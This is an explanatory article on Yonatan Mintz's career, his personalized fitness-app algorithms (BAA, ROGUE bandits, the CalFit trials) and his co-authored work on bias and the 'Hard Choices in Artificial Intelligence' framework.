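# Yonatan Mintz: career, research and the path to AI safety

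## Education, posts and fields of work

Yonatan Mintz is an operations researcher and an assistant professor of industrial and systems engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He mainly designs algorithms that learn how an individual responds to a treatment, a goal or a reminder, and then choose what to offer that person next. Since 2019 he has also published on bias in automated decisions and on AI safety, the study of how to build and run AI systems that do not cause serious harm. His main paper on these subjects is "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" (2021), co-written with Roel Dobbe and Thomas Krendl Gilbert.

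### Operations research and AI safety

Operations research uses mathematical models, statistics and optimization to make better decisions. A typical problem has an objective, which is a number to maximize or minimize, and constraints, such as a budget or the hours that a clinic's nurses can work. The researcher writes both as formulas and computes the decision that best meets the objective within the constraints. This can be very hard even when the problem is easy to state. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion possible routes, so researchers use methods that don't require checking every one.

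In American universities the subject often belongs to industrial engineering, whose practitioners design and improve whole systems of people, machines, materials and information, such as factories or hospital wards. UW-Madison's *Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists four research areas for Mintz's department: advanced manufacturing and industrial AI; operations research, optimization and analytics; human factors and ergonomics (fitting work and equipment to the people who use them); and health systems engineering. Mintz takes his methods mainly from operations research, optimization and analytics, and most of his problems from health systems engineering.

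Many of those problems involve a sequence of decisions, where today's choice changes what is possible tomorrow. If the decision maker knows how the system responds, dynamic programming gives the answer by working backwards from the end. The value of being in state s at time t is the best that any action a can achieve, counting the immediate reward r and the expected value of the state s′ that comes next:

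V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + E V_{t+1}(s′) ]

Usually nobody knows the rewards or the responses beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning for that situation, the system chooses actions and improves from the rewards that follow.

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from a row of slot machines. It is a model of repeated choice among actions whose average rewards are unknown, so that the only way to learn them is to try them. Suppose a fitness app can send one of two messages each morning, and a certain user goes for a walk on 50% of the days with message A and 30% of the days with message B. An app that knew this would always send A. An app that does not know it has to spend some days on B to find out, and each of those days costs 0.2 walks on average. The running total of this cost is the regret, the reward lost by following a policy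 instead of the best possible one. After T days it comes to

T·μ* − (μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_T)

where μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ_t the average reward of the action on day t. A good algorithm keeps the regret growing much more slowly than T. The textbook version assumes that the averages never change, which is a poor description of people, who get bored of messages.

All of these methods take the objective as given, but someone has to choose it, and a poor choice can do harm however good the mathematics is. Training an AI system follows the same pattern, with engineers picking a number and an algorithm pushing it up or down, so operations research is relevant to AI safety. In a public lecture, PBS Wisconsin's *AI Safety and Ethics in a Time of Generative AI*, Mintz says he speaks as someone who designs systems, not as an ethicist or philosopher. He says his field tends to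 treat safety as a matter of finding the right objective and optimizing it under constraints, which he finds useful at the design stage but inadequate as a full account of safety. One of his examples is a plan for diabetes care that did very well on the total number of patients with controlled blood sugar, partly by neglecting patients who would respond badly or cost too much to treat.

AI safety also includes work on whether much more capable systems could escape human control. The lecture focuses more on present uses, such as medical decisions, driverless cars and face recognition. "There's not one single standard for safety," Mintz told PBS Wisconsin in a separate report, and much of his writing on the subject is about what engineers should do without one.

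### From Georgia Tech to Berkeley

Mintz discovered industrial engineering through a high school engineering competition, according to UW-Madison's *Focus on new faculty*. He earned a bachelor's degree in industrial and systems engineering, with a concentration in operations research, from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2012. He then worked in supply chains at the South Milwaukee site of Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker. He expected to make a career in business but soon changed his mind. His next job was in data science at Google, where he saw some of what machine learning could do and became curious about its uses for society. The two jobs together lasted about a year, according to UW-Madison's *Yonatan Mintz*, and in 2013 he received a departmental fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley.

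Mintz completed a doctorate in industrial engineering and operations research at Berkeley in spring 2018, with a dissertation titled *Precision Analytics: Learning and Optimization in the Personalized Setting*. Anil Aswani chaired the committee, and the other members were Philip Kaminsky and Peter Bartlett, a machine learning theorist.

It starts from a change in the available data. Statisticians have traditionally drawn conclusions from a little information about each of many people, but phones and wearable sensors produce a long record of a single person, which Mintz calls "deep sampled" data. He calls using such records to set a separate policy for each individual "precision analytics". The introduction gives two examples of what goes wrong without it. Advertisers who targeted people by their browsing history kept showing them similar ads until people stopped paying attention, an effect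 called banner blindness. Fitness trackers set exercise goals from government guidelines or the averages of all their users, so the goals are too easy for some people and too hard for others, and both groups may lose interest.

The whole dissertation deals with two difficulties: the decision maker has scarce resources or faces high-risk decisions, and has only partial knowledge of how a person will react. The first of the three main chapters addresses the second difficulty. It models a person as choosing whatever gives the most utility, while the person's motivation shifts over time in response to earlier decisions and outside encouragement. Mintz notes that social scientists had described such shifts, but mostly in qualitative terms that an optimization program cannot use. The chapter expresses them as equations that standard commercial software can fit to incomplete data.

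One of the other two chapters deals with expensive, infrequent decisions, such as scheduling clinic appointments on a limited budget, where a new plan every week or month is enough. The other deals with cheap decisions made daily or more often. For these, Mintz drops the standard assumption that each action's average reward stays fixed and introduces ROGUE bandits, in which an action can lose its effect with repetition and regain it with rest.

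Most of the tests are in healthcare. The first two of these chapters use data from a trial of a diabetes prevention program delivered by mobile phone, and the third includes a simulated program to increase physical activity. The results are therefore comparisons on existing data and in simulation, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which the algorithm sets people's goals. The Berkeley group ran such a trial separately, with a fitness app.

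Each chapter corresponds to a journal paper. According to the publication list *Yonatan Mintz* in the CSAuthors database, the behavioral model appeared in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2019, the bandit paper in *Operations Research* in 2020, and the chapter on costly decisions in October 2023, more than five years after the degree. The list also shows a side interest from his Berkeley years that the dissertation leaves out. In 2017 and 2018 Mintz published on controlling heating and air conditioning, on electricity prices that would even out demand, and on local water storage in developing countries.

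### Postdoctoral work and Wisconsin

Mintz returned to Georgia Tech in 2018 for a two-year postdoctoral fellowship in the department where he had been an undergraduate. Health remained the main application of his work. *Locally Interpretable Predictions of Parkinson's Disease Progression* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) addresses a doctor's need to know what a forecast about a patient is based on, a problem that the earlier work on exercise had not raised in the same way. His first papers on bias and fairness date from the same two years, as does a conference version of "Hard Choices".

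In 2017 Mintz was a finalist for the Pierskalla Best Paper Award, a prize for health applications of operations research. In 2019 he received the best poster award at a workshop on AI for social good at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

Mintz moved to Wisconsin in late summer 2020. According to UW-Madison, he was drawn by the department's strength in both optimization and health systems engineering, and by its long record of work with medical researchers. That record includes a center founded in the late 1980s by Dave Gustafson, who joined the university in 1966 and helped form the department, according to a UW-Madison obituary. The center's first computer system supported patients with HIV or AIDS. Mintz planned to work on mobile health apps, individualized doses of the blood thinner heparin in intensive care, and further research on Parkinson's disease. He also wanted to find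 technical remedies for bias in automated decisions. He describes these projects collectively as "human-sensitive" machine learning and optimization.

In the fall of 2024 and again in 2025, Mintz taught dynamic programming in a course shared with computer science. In spring 2026 he taught supply chain management for logistics, which was also the subject of his job at Caterpillar.

He has remained an assistant professor, the first rank on the American tenure track. The department's spring 2026 newsletter lists him at that rank, as did his page with the university's speakers' program (Badger Talks, *Yonatan Mintz*) as of September 2026. *College faculty reach career milestones* (Meiller, 2026) lists 16 members of the engineering college promoted to associate professor in the 2025–26 academic year, and Mintz is not among them.

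On that page, Mintz offers three talks: one on personalized treatment, one on community health workers and diabetes, and one on "hard choices" in AI safety. The Middleton Chamber invited local businesses near Madison to hear the last of these over lunch on 22 October 2025 (*Hard Choices in AI Safety in the Age of Generative AI*, 2025). In July 2023, Mintz led a campus discussion of AI ethics and privacy with Kaiping Chen, another Wisconsin faculty member, as part of UW-Madison's webinar series on AI.

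### Two circles of collaborators

Mintz's co-authors on the safety papers were at Berkeley when he was, but in other departments. Thomas Krendl Gilbert designed his own doctorate there, in machine ethics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and now runs Hortus AI, a company that aims to help local communities adopt AI on their own terms, according to New America's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*. He finished the degree in 2021 and went on to a postdoctoral post at Cornell Tech, according to CHAI (2021), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Mintz and Gilbert may have met through the graduate assembly, the representative body of Berkeley's graduate students. In his dissertation's acknowledgements, Mintz thanks Gilbert among colleagues from the assembly for late nights and advocacy. In the PBS lecture, Mintz traces his thinking about bias to talks with an unnamed colleague who began in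 sociology and then made up his own major in AI ethics, a description that fits Gilbert.

Roel Dobbe came from control engineering, the study of how to steer physical systems such as power grids. According to TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, Dobbe did a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley from 2013 to 2018, the same years as Mintz, with one adviser from Berkeley's energy group. Mintz has written papers on heating and electricity prices, so the two had some technical ground in common. After the doctorate, Dobbe spent two years at the AI Now Institute in New York, and is now an assistant professor at Delft who studies AI systems together with the institutions around them.

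CSAuthors lists 25 publications by Mintz between 2017 and 2024, including the dissertation and some papers that appear twice, as preprint and as journal article. Only four of the 25 titles are about bias, fairness or AI safety, and two of those are versions of "Hard Choices".

Mintz's health collaborations began earlier and have produced more. Aswani, then an assistant professor in Berkeley's industrial engineering department, was his doctoral adviser. Kaminsky, a professor in the same department, worked on production and supply chains before health. According to CITRIS's *Professor Philip M. Kaminsky*, he had an early job in production engineering at the drug company Merck and chaired the department from 2011 to 2016. The clinical knowledge came from the School of Nursing at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Mintz worked with Yoshimi Fukuoka and Elena Flowers.

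Fukuoka, a professor of physiological nursing, had been working on the practical problem before Mintz started the doctorate. UCSF's *Yoshimi Fukuoka, RN, PhD, FAAN* lists an award for a mobile diabetes prevention program from 2011 to 2013 and a National Science Foundation grant from 2014 to 2017 for mathematical models of behavior change in personalized weight-loss programs. The second grant's subject closely matches that of the dissertation's first main chapter. In an article from the UCSF School of Nursing, Fukuoka explained that the work was needed because many people cannot keep up a new habit for more than six months, and the programs that carry them past that point require a lot of money and staff time. A phone costs far less than a counselor, but its software must be able to determine what to ask of each person.

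## Berkeley research: algorithms that adapt to one person

To address that problem, the Berkeley group developed the behavioral analytics algorithm (BAA), which fits a model of how one person responds to goals and then picks the goals that should work best. Mintz and his colleagues first designed it for weight-loss programs. They then made a simpler version that sets daily step goals and tested it on people through CalFit, an iPhone app. A related method, the ROGUE bandit, chooses which kind of message to send each day.

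### How the BAA works

The general model comes from Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents*. A coordinator, such as a clinic, wants to influence many people on a limited budget. It can see roughly what each person does, but it can't see their motivation. On day t the clinic offers an incentive π, such as a step goal or a counseling visit, and the person makes a decision u, such as how much to eat and walk. The person's physical state x (body weight, for example) and motivational state θ then change:

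u_t = the u that maximizes f(x_{t+1}, u, θ_t, π_t)

x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t)

θ_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t, θ_t, π_t)

Here f is the person's utility, and "myopic" means the person looks only one day ahead. The clinic has to look further ahead because, in the third equation, tomorrow's motivation depends on today's incentive. A goal that gets a good result today can make the person harder to motivate next week.

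CalFit uses a simpler version, without diet or weight. Zhou, Mintz and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Mobile Fitness Apps using Reinforcement Learning*, model a day's steps as the number u that maximizes

−(u − u_b)² + p_t · min(u − g_t, 0)

where u_b is the person's habitual number of steps, g_t is the day's goal and p_t measures how strongly the person responds to goals. The first term is a penalty for departing from habit in either direction. The second is a penalty for falling short of the goal, with no bonus for exceeding it. The response to goals then changes overnight:

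p_{t+1} = γ·p_t + μ if the person met the goal, and γ·p_t otherwise

The researchers set γ at 0.85, so goals lose 15% of their force each day unless the person meets one. Meeting a goal adds μ, which represents a gain in self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to do something.

An invented example shows why the level of the goal matters. Suppose a woman habitually walks 6,000 steps, with p at 3,000 and μ at 600. For any goal above her habit, under the formula, she walks the goal or u_b + p/2 steps (7,500 here), whichever is lower. If the goal is 10,000, she walks 7,500 steps on the first day. Because she misses the goal, p drops to 2,550 and she walks 7,275 the next day. After ten misses in a row, she is down to about 6,300. If the goal is 7,500, she also walks 7,500 steps on the first day, but she meets the goal, so p rises to 3,150 and she can manage 7,575 the next day. If her goals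 keep rising to match what she can manage, her steps approach 8,000. A goal of 6,000 would build her confidence but wouldn't add any steps while it was in place.

The app doesn't know u_b, p or μ, so the first step of the BAA is to estimate them from the person's past goals and steps. It looks for the values whose predicted step counts come closest to the recorded ones, adding up the absolute differences over all the days with data. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from people's behavior what they are trying to achieve. (Critics dispute how much behavior can reveal about what people want.)

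The estimation is awkward because every candidate set of values implies a new best choice for the person on every day, which puts one optimization problem inside another. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. One such variable might record whether the person met the goal on a given day. In that form, calculating one user's goals took less than a second on average.

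The second step takes the estimates as given and searches for the best sequence of future goals. The CalFit equations define "best" as the sequence that maximizes the predicted step count on the person's worst future day, because that choice produced the largest increases in the group's simulations. The app repeated both steps every week, using the person's full history.

Mintz and colleagues proved that the general method is asymptotically optimal, which means that as data accumulate, its incentives approach those a clinic would choose if it knew each person's true parameters. The proof assumes that people behave as the model describes and that the incentives vary enough for the data to distinguish one set of parameters from another. A clinic can create this variation by adding small random changes to the incentives. The proof doesn't show how good the goals will be after ten weeks.

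The same paper simulates a five-month weight-loss program for 30 people, using parameters estimated from the mobile diabetes prevention trial that also supplied data for the dissertation. Counseling visits are the main cost. For each person, the algorithm predicts the result of each possible number of visits, then divides the available visits among the group. In the real trial, 18 people lost at least 5% of their body weight. With its better settings, the algorithm matched that number using 40–60% of the visits. A simpler rule, which favored people already close to the target and set step goals 10% above their recent counts, needed 80–95%. However, the simulated people followed the same equations that the algorithm used to predict their behavior, and real patients would be less predictable.

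### The CalFit trial

*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of the step-goal version with 64 Berkeley staff members in the fall of 2016. Their average age was 41, and 83% were women. They installed CalFit, which counted steps with the iPhone's own sensors. In the first week, the run-in, everyone received the same goals, which rose from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The app then randomly assigned 34 people to personalized goals and 30 to a fixed goal of 10,000 steps through the tenth week. It notified both groups of their goal at 8 a.m. and sent congratulations if they reached it by 8 p.m. The researchers provided no coaching because they wanted to isolate the effect of the goals.

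Daily steps fell in both groups, by 390 with personalized goals and by 1,350 with the fixed goal, a difference of 960 steps (95% confidence interval 90 to 1,830; P = .03). The trial is evidence that personalized goals limited a decline, but it doesn't show that they got people to walk more than they normally would.

Zhou and colleagues think the decline was mostly a result of measuring from the run-in. The participants had just joined a fitness study, could watch their step counts and had goals that many of them could easily beat. They averaged about 7,300 steps a day during the run-in, well above even that week's highest goal and probably more than usual for them, though nobody had measured their ordinary walking beforehand. Both groups went through the same run-in, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the trial doesn't show whether either group ended up above or below its normal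 level.

The difference of 960 steps is also less certain than it may look, because it comes from a statistical model fitted to all ten weeks, and the weekly averages are less consistent. The two groups stayed fairly close through week 7, and the personalized group walked less in weeks 3 and 6. Its lead was 467 steps in week 8, 274 in week 9 and 1,078 in week 10. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the goals began to matter once the initial enthusiasm had worn off. That could be right, but the BAA's own equations would imply an earlier gap, since at γ = 0.85 a goal that someone keeps missing loses half its effect in under five days. A longer trial would have shown whether the larger lead in week 10 lasted.

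Missing data are another problem. Only 17 people in the personalized group and 16 in the fixed-goal group used the app without a gap of seven days or more, and step counts were missing mainly because participants had not turned the app on. Among these 33 regular users, daily steps held steady in the personalized group and fell by 1,500 in the fixed-goal group. This looks better for the BAA, but people chose whether to keep using the app, so random assignment no longer fully protects the comparison from bias.

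The group with personalized goals met its goals on 34% of days in the final week, compared with 19% for the group with the fixed goal. Some of the difference is because the personalized goals were lower on average. The result fits the theory that goals should be hard but possible, although questionnaires showed no significant change in either group's perceived barriers to exercise.

Even if the whole difference is real, the trial doesn't show that the BAA's mathematics was necessary. The personalized goals differed from the fixed one in that they suited the individual, changed over time and were usually lower. A much simpler rule can do all of that. Some earlier researchers set each day's goal at the 60th percentile of the person's last ten days, a number the person had exceeded on about four of them. Zhou and colleagues report that one trial of this rule found a gain of 1,130 steps over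 a fixed goal of 10,000 after six months, which is at least as large as the CalFit gain, though participants were also paid for meeting goals.

Personalization doesn't always help. MobiHealthNews reported on a phone-based study of 1,075 people who averaged 2,914 steps a day at the start. Coaching messages based on each person's own activity added 254 steps a day, not significantly more than the 226 added by plain reminders to reach 10,000 steps. The study personalized the messages and not the goals, so it doesn't contradict the CalFit trial, but it is a reason for caution about CalFit, a small trial with a P value of .03. CalFit's participants were also mostly well-educated women at one university, all with iPhones and all wanting to exercise more.

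### The Fitbit claim

In its 2020 profile of Mintz, UW-Madison wrote that the app had outperformed Fitbit in a randomized trial run with UCSF's School of Nursing. The staff trial fits most of that description, but it had no Fitbit group, and its control group also used CalFit, with a fixed goal.

The same is true of a second trial, which Zhou and colleagues ran with 13 Berkeley students in the first half of 2017. Daily steps fell by 1,520 among the seven students with a fixed goal of 10,000 and rose by 700 among the six with personalized goals, a difference of 2,220 (p = 0.039). This is the more impressive result because one group increased its walking, but that group had only six people. They also started about 1,400 steps a day below the others, and people who happen to have a low first week tend to return to their usual level whatever their goals are. The researchers wrote that they could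 not yet tell whether the BAA caused the difference or whether any changing goal would have done as well, and proposed comparing it with a rule like the 60th-percentile one.

A trial of roughly that kind does appear in a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2017), a website that tracks clinical trials. The plan was to assign 40 Berkeley students to four groups between February and May 2017:

| Group | Step goals | Messages |
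|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | None listed |
| 2 | Averaged | Random |
| 3 | Set by algorithm | Random |
| 4 | Set by algorithm | Chosen by algorithm |

Comparing the second and third groups could have shown whether the algorithm was better than simple averaging. The dates and setting overlap with those of the 13-student trial, so the two may be parts of the same project. The record contains no results and no Fitbit group.

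None of these trials supports the claim as UW-Madison worded it. The most likely explanation is that "Fitbit" was shorthand for a fixed goal of 10,000 steps. ASU Now's *Putting a new spin on behavior change* (2019) makes the same connection, opening with an imaginary new Fitbit owner trying to reach 10,000 steps a day. The UW-Madison profile also describes an app that learns its users' food preferences. The weight-loss model included diet, but CalFit's algorithm worked only with steps, so the profile may have treated two projects as one. The trials do support a narrower claim, that personalized goals did better than a fixed goal of 10,000 steps within the same app over ten weeks.

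### ROGUE bandits

The BAA plans a sequence of goals, while ROGUE bandits choose among actions, such as messages, that wear out with use and recover with rest. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give each action its own state x, which one can think of as its freshness:

x′ = proj(A·x + B·π + K)

Here x′ is tomorrow's state, and π is 1 if the app uses the action today and 0 otherwise. A determines how much of today's freshness carries over, B is the effect of using the action, and K is the recovery. The projection proj keeps the result within a fixed range. The expected reward, g(θ, x), depends on the state x and on a parameter θ that doesn't change, such as how much the person likes that kind of message in general.

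For example, a message's freshness might follow x′ = 0.8x − 0.3π + 0.2, clipped between 0 and 1. A fresh message starts at x = 1. One use lowers x to 0.70 and a second lowers it to 0.46. If the app then rests the message, x recovers to 0.57 after one day and 0.65 after two. Five uses in a row from the start would lower x to 0.

Suppose for simplicity that the reward equals x. An app that sends this message every day soon earns no reward. If it alternates between two such messages, it earns about 0.33 a day in the long run, and if it rotates among three, it earns about 0.61. An ordinary bandit algorithm settles on the single best message it finds, which is the worst strategy here.

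The theory assumes A, B and K are known, so the algorithm has to learn θ and the starting state of each action. It uses maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the values that make the observed rewards most probable. The app only observes a reward for the message it sends, but the state equation also covers the days when a message isn't sent, so the algorithm can estimate how fresh a message is now even if the app last sent it two weeks ago.

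It then has to decide whether to send the message that looks best or one that it knows less about. The group's policy, ROGUE-UCB, does this with upper confidence bounds. First it tries every action once. After that, it calculates each day the highest expected reward that each action could plausibly have:

UCB_a = max of g(θ, x_t) over all (θ, x_0) with D/n ≤ A(t)·√(4 log t / n)

In this formula, n is the number of times the app has used action a, and x_t is the state that follows from the starting state x_0. D measures how far the rewards predicted by a candidate pair (θ, x_0) differ from those predicted by the best estimate, and A(t) is a factor from the proof, unrelated to the A above. The policy picks the action with the highest bound. An action can have a high bound because it seems good or because the app has rarely tried it, in which case trying it supplies the missing information.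 As n grows, the range of plausible values shrinks, and the policy chooses poor actions less often.

Because no single action is best every day, regret is now measured against a policy that knows all the parameters and picks the best action each time. Mintz and colleagues proved that the expected regret of ROGUE-UCB grows at most in proportion to log T, where T is the number of days, provided that the data keep the actions distinguishable. An algorithm that never stops making the same mistake has linear regret, which grows in proportion to T. Going from 100 days to 10,000 multiplies linear regret by 100 but only about doubles logarithmic regret. Logarithmic growth is also the best rate possible in the standard problem with fixed average rewards, so ROGUE-UCB matches that rate while allowing for boredom and recovery. The guarantee does depend on the model being right about how people get bored.

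The group then tested a "tuned" version that replaces the proof's very cautious bounds with tighter ones, which work better in practice but don't carry the same guarantee. They compared it with five other policies, including random choice. In a test with two invented actions and 20,000 choices, the tuned version's regret grew logarithmically, while the others' appeared to grow linearly. Two algorithms designed for changing rewards did worse than random choice. They were built for rewards that change only occasionally and for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's choices, but in this test the choices caused the changes.

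The second test produced the paper's best-known result, a gain of about 1,000 steps a day over the next best algorithm. It used records from the mobile diabetes prevention trial, in which all participants received the same message each day, from one of five categories such as knowledge, motivation or social support. The researchers used these records and the daily step counts to estimate how each participant responded to each category, and then simulated 1,000 days of messages for each of them.

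The 1,000-step difference is therefore between simulated people, and the simulation used the same kind of model as ROGUE-UCB. It shows that the method works well if people get bored and recover roughly as the equations describe, but it doesn't show whether they do. The four-group student trial was meant to test messages chosen by an algorithm on real people, but its record does not include the algorithm's name.

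## From biased predictions to AI safety

CalFit's researchers themselves decided that it should aim to get people to walk more. This caused little trouble among volunteers who wanted to exercise, but people often disagree about what a system used in policing, hiring or medicine should aim for. Mintz's papers with Gilbert and Dobbe discuss how engineers should handle such disagreements.

Mintz says his interest in bias began in talks with a colleague. The rest of his path to AI safety is inferred from the papers and their dates.

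### Bias and intuition

In 2018, before Mintz joined them, Gilbert and Dobbe presented a position paper with two other Berkeley researchers, Dean and Kohli, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. CHAI's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert Publishes "A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making"* (2018) reproduces the abstract. Most of the fairness debate had concerned biases already in the training data. The paper drew attention to two other kinds: technical bias, which comes from the way engineers build a system, and emergent bias, which comes from using it. For example, if a model sends more police to places with many past arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the new data will seem to confirm the prediction.

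Mintz, by then at Georgia Tech, joined Gilbert for the next paper, *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making* (Gilbert and Mintz, 2019). They argue that people who call an algorithm "biased" tend to treat it like a prejudiced person, which makes the real problem harder to find. Gilbert and Mintz instead examine why its output strikes people as wrong, borrowing the term "alief" from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. An alief is an automatic, emotional response that can persist despite what a person knows, such as fear on a high skywalk that the person believes is safe. Gilbert and Mintz describe the reverse case, an "alief-discordant belief", in which a model produces an explicit claim that clashes with its designers' moral intuitions.

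One of their cases involves image captions. Other researchers had found that a captioning model could describe a woman snowboarding as a man because it associated men with sports. This clashed with the researchers' intuition that anyone can snowboard, so they changed the training to reward the model for confusing male and female words when a picture gave too little evidence of gender.

Gilbert and Mintz think this fix was too quick. It sorted words into "male" and "female", which built a simple binary view of gender into the model. It also treated the problem as a shortage of women in the data, when the intuition was that gender shouldn't matter here at all. They recommend more reading in social science and more diverse teams. Their criticism of the two categories is fair, but their criticism about the missing intuition is weaker. A model that doesn't favor either gender without evidence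 no longer infers gender from the snowboard, which addresses much of that intuition.

Engineers can also accept a model's results too easily. Two researchers trained a neural network to predict sexual orientation from photos on dating sites, and concluded that facial features can reveal it. Gilbert and Mintz point out that people choose dating photos partly to show their orientation to possible partners, so the model may have learned differences between the photos rather than between the faces.

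The "therapy" in the title means working through such clashes without suppressing either side. To make this easier, Gilbert and Mintz assign duties to each part of a project:

- **Data** should come with a record of why people collected them and what they assumed. They should also be public, so that the people they describe can challenge them.
- **Models** should be easy to interpret and alter, and outside specialists should be able to question their assumptions.
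- **Engineers** should learn how bias usually arises, look for clashes before the public finds them, and be able to explain them to colleagues, lawyers and other professionals.

If the data fall short, responsibility passes to the people who choose and train the model. If the model falls short too, it passes to the engineers who use it, and those who neglect their duties are morally, perhaps legally, responsible for the harm. This at least prevents everyone from blaming the data. But some of the duties are hard to meet in Mintz's own field, where researchers usually can't publish patients' records. The paper also leaves engineers to do most of the reconciling, and their intuitions may differ from those of the people their system affects.

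### The face recognition dispute

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* considers those other people. The first version, which Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) circulated from November 2019, starts with a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. It reported a number of false matches, 40% of them involving people of color, and concluded the service was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a serious task.

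Dobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon and the ACLU meant different things by safety. Amazon judged Rekognition by how it worked for customers who used it as intended, while the ACLU judged it by what the public could count on when police used it. A test both sides accepted could measure how often Rekognition makes mistakes at each threshold, but it couldn't determine who should bear the risk of those mistakes.

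The paper called this problem "normative uncertainty". By 2021 the three had narrowed that term to facts about what people want that a system doesn't know yet but could learn. They used "normative indeterminacy" for cases where there is no agreed standard to learn yet. Their disagreement with much of AI safety research is largely about how common those cases are.

Mintz stated his motives most clearly between the two versions, when he joined UW-Madison in 2020 and told the university that he wanted algorithms to "work for us instead of the other way around". In a June 2021 preprint of the journal article, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) ask what it will mean for AI systems "to work for us". The published version uses "machine politics" instead. The similar wording suggests that Mintz had the same concern in his health research and in the safety papers, but the phrase is common, and any of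 the three could have written it.

### Three views of vagueness

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (2021) is a journal article by Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, who state that they contributed equally, so Mintz can't take sole credit for any of its ideas. They define value alignment as the attempt to build systems that can learn the structure of human values. Their own approach is sociotechnical, meaning that it treats a technology and the people, organizations and rules around it as one system. They adopt the view from systems engineering that safety comes from how all these parts interact, so engineers can't establish it by examining the algorithm alone.

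The article's argument begins with the old puzzle of the heap. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? "Safe" and "fair" are similarly vague. The article matches three philosophical views of vagueness with three approaches to AI.

Epistemicists think an exact number of grains makes a heap, even if nobody knows it. Applied to values, this means one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another, and more information could reveal which. The matching approach is preference learning, in which a system observes what people do and works out what they want. Dobbe and colleagues object that there may be too little behavior to observe, and that collecting more data can mean surveillance or manipulation.

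Ontic incomparabilists think that even complete knowledge of the world wouldn't reveal a boundary. In ethics this becomes value pluralism, the view that no single scheme can account for all human values. The corresponding form of feedback is refusal, which means rejecting a system outright. One critic, for instance, compares face recognition to plutonium. The article objects that refusal alone may not lead to a more just society.

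Semantic indeterminists think the boundary is wherever a community of speakers puts it, so two Greek cities could define "heap" differently without either being wrong. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with research on fairness, which offers many definitions of bias and tools for making outcomes more equitable between groups. But engineers and the public can mean different things by "fair". A team would still need preference learning to find out what people want, and it would need refusal as a way to protect the values its fairness measure leaves out.

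These pairings are looser than the article implies. An engineer can learn preferences from behavior without believing that every vague word has an exact boundary, and someone can reject face recognition simply because it makes too many mistakes. Regardless of the pairings, each kind of feedback misses something, and a team that relies on only one may not notice what. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that communities have to set the boundaries themselves, through deliberation that continues as the system changes.

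### Parity, from one person to many

They explain why this is difficult with an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) sets out Chang's argument with two desserts. Suppose someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If the desserts were equally tasty, adding whipped cream that slightly improved the pie should make it tastier than the sorbet. Often it doesn't, so the desserts weren't equal. A skeptic could say that the person is just unsure which is tastier. Chang answers that people have authority over how things taste to them. Even so, they can surely be unsure about a close comparison.

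Chang calls a choice hard when the options are on a par, and thinks people can resolve it by committing to one of them. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she gives the example of choosing between law and philosophy. Once she has committed to becoming a philosopher, the commitment itself gives her more reason to be one.

Chang had a single chooser in mind. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to all of a system's stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in it or affected by it, which they say makes hard choices political. This changes the idea a good deal. A patient may clearly prefer privacy while a hospital clearly prefers more data, but this is a disagreement, and neither of them faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. A group also has no single will to commit with, so in the article a commitment becomes a pledge by developers about how the system will operate. Stakeholders can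 then dissent, which shows developers that the pledge needs revising. Dobbe and colleagues take this role for dissent from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on democracy, which supports their proposal better than parity does.

### The four activities

The resulting scheme, the HCAI framework, divides development into four activities. Teams can return to any of them as new disagreements come up.

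| Activity | What people decide | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification | What the system is for, whom it serves and who runs it | Inclusion or resolution: hearing more people, or settling on workable requirements |
| Featurization | What the model can represent | Underfeaturized or misfeaturized: leaving out something important, or modeling something in a way that does harm |
| Optimization | What counts as good performance | Verification or validation: checking the system against its specification, or against real use |
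| Integration | How people oversee the system once it is running | Exit or voice: being able to leave, or being able to change it |

Suppose an employer offers its staff a step-goal app, with cheaper health insurance for anyone who meets the goals. The employer wants the app to lower costs, some staff want it to help them get fitter, and a wheelchair user objects to counting steps at all. Hearing everyone makes the plan more legitimate, but somebody eventually has to write the app's requirements.

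The next problem is featurization, or choosing which information the model uses. If the model includes only goals and steps, as CalFit's did, a knee injury looks like a loss of motivation. Medical records would correct the mistake, but many employees wouldn't want the app to have them.

Engineers have to divide their testing time between verification and validation. During optimization, they can verify that the software finds the goals with the highest predicted step counts. They also need to validate the app with real users, who might walk on an injured knee to keep the discount.

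Once the app is running, an employee who dislikes it can exit by deleting it, but only by giving up the discount. Voice might mean a way to get swimming counted. Dobbe and colleagues want people to have both exit and voice, because users are citizens as well as customers.

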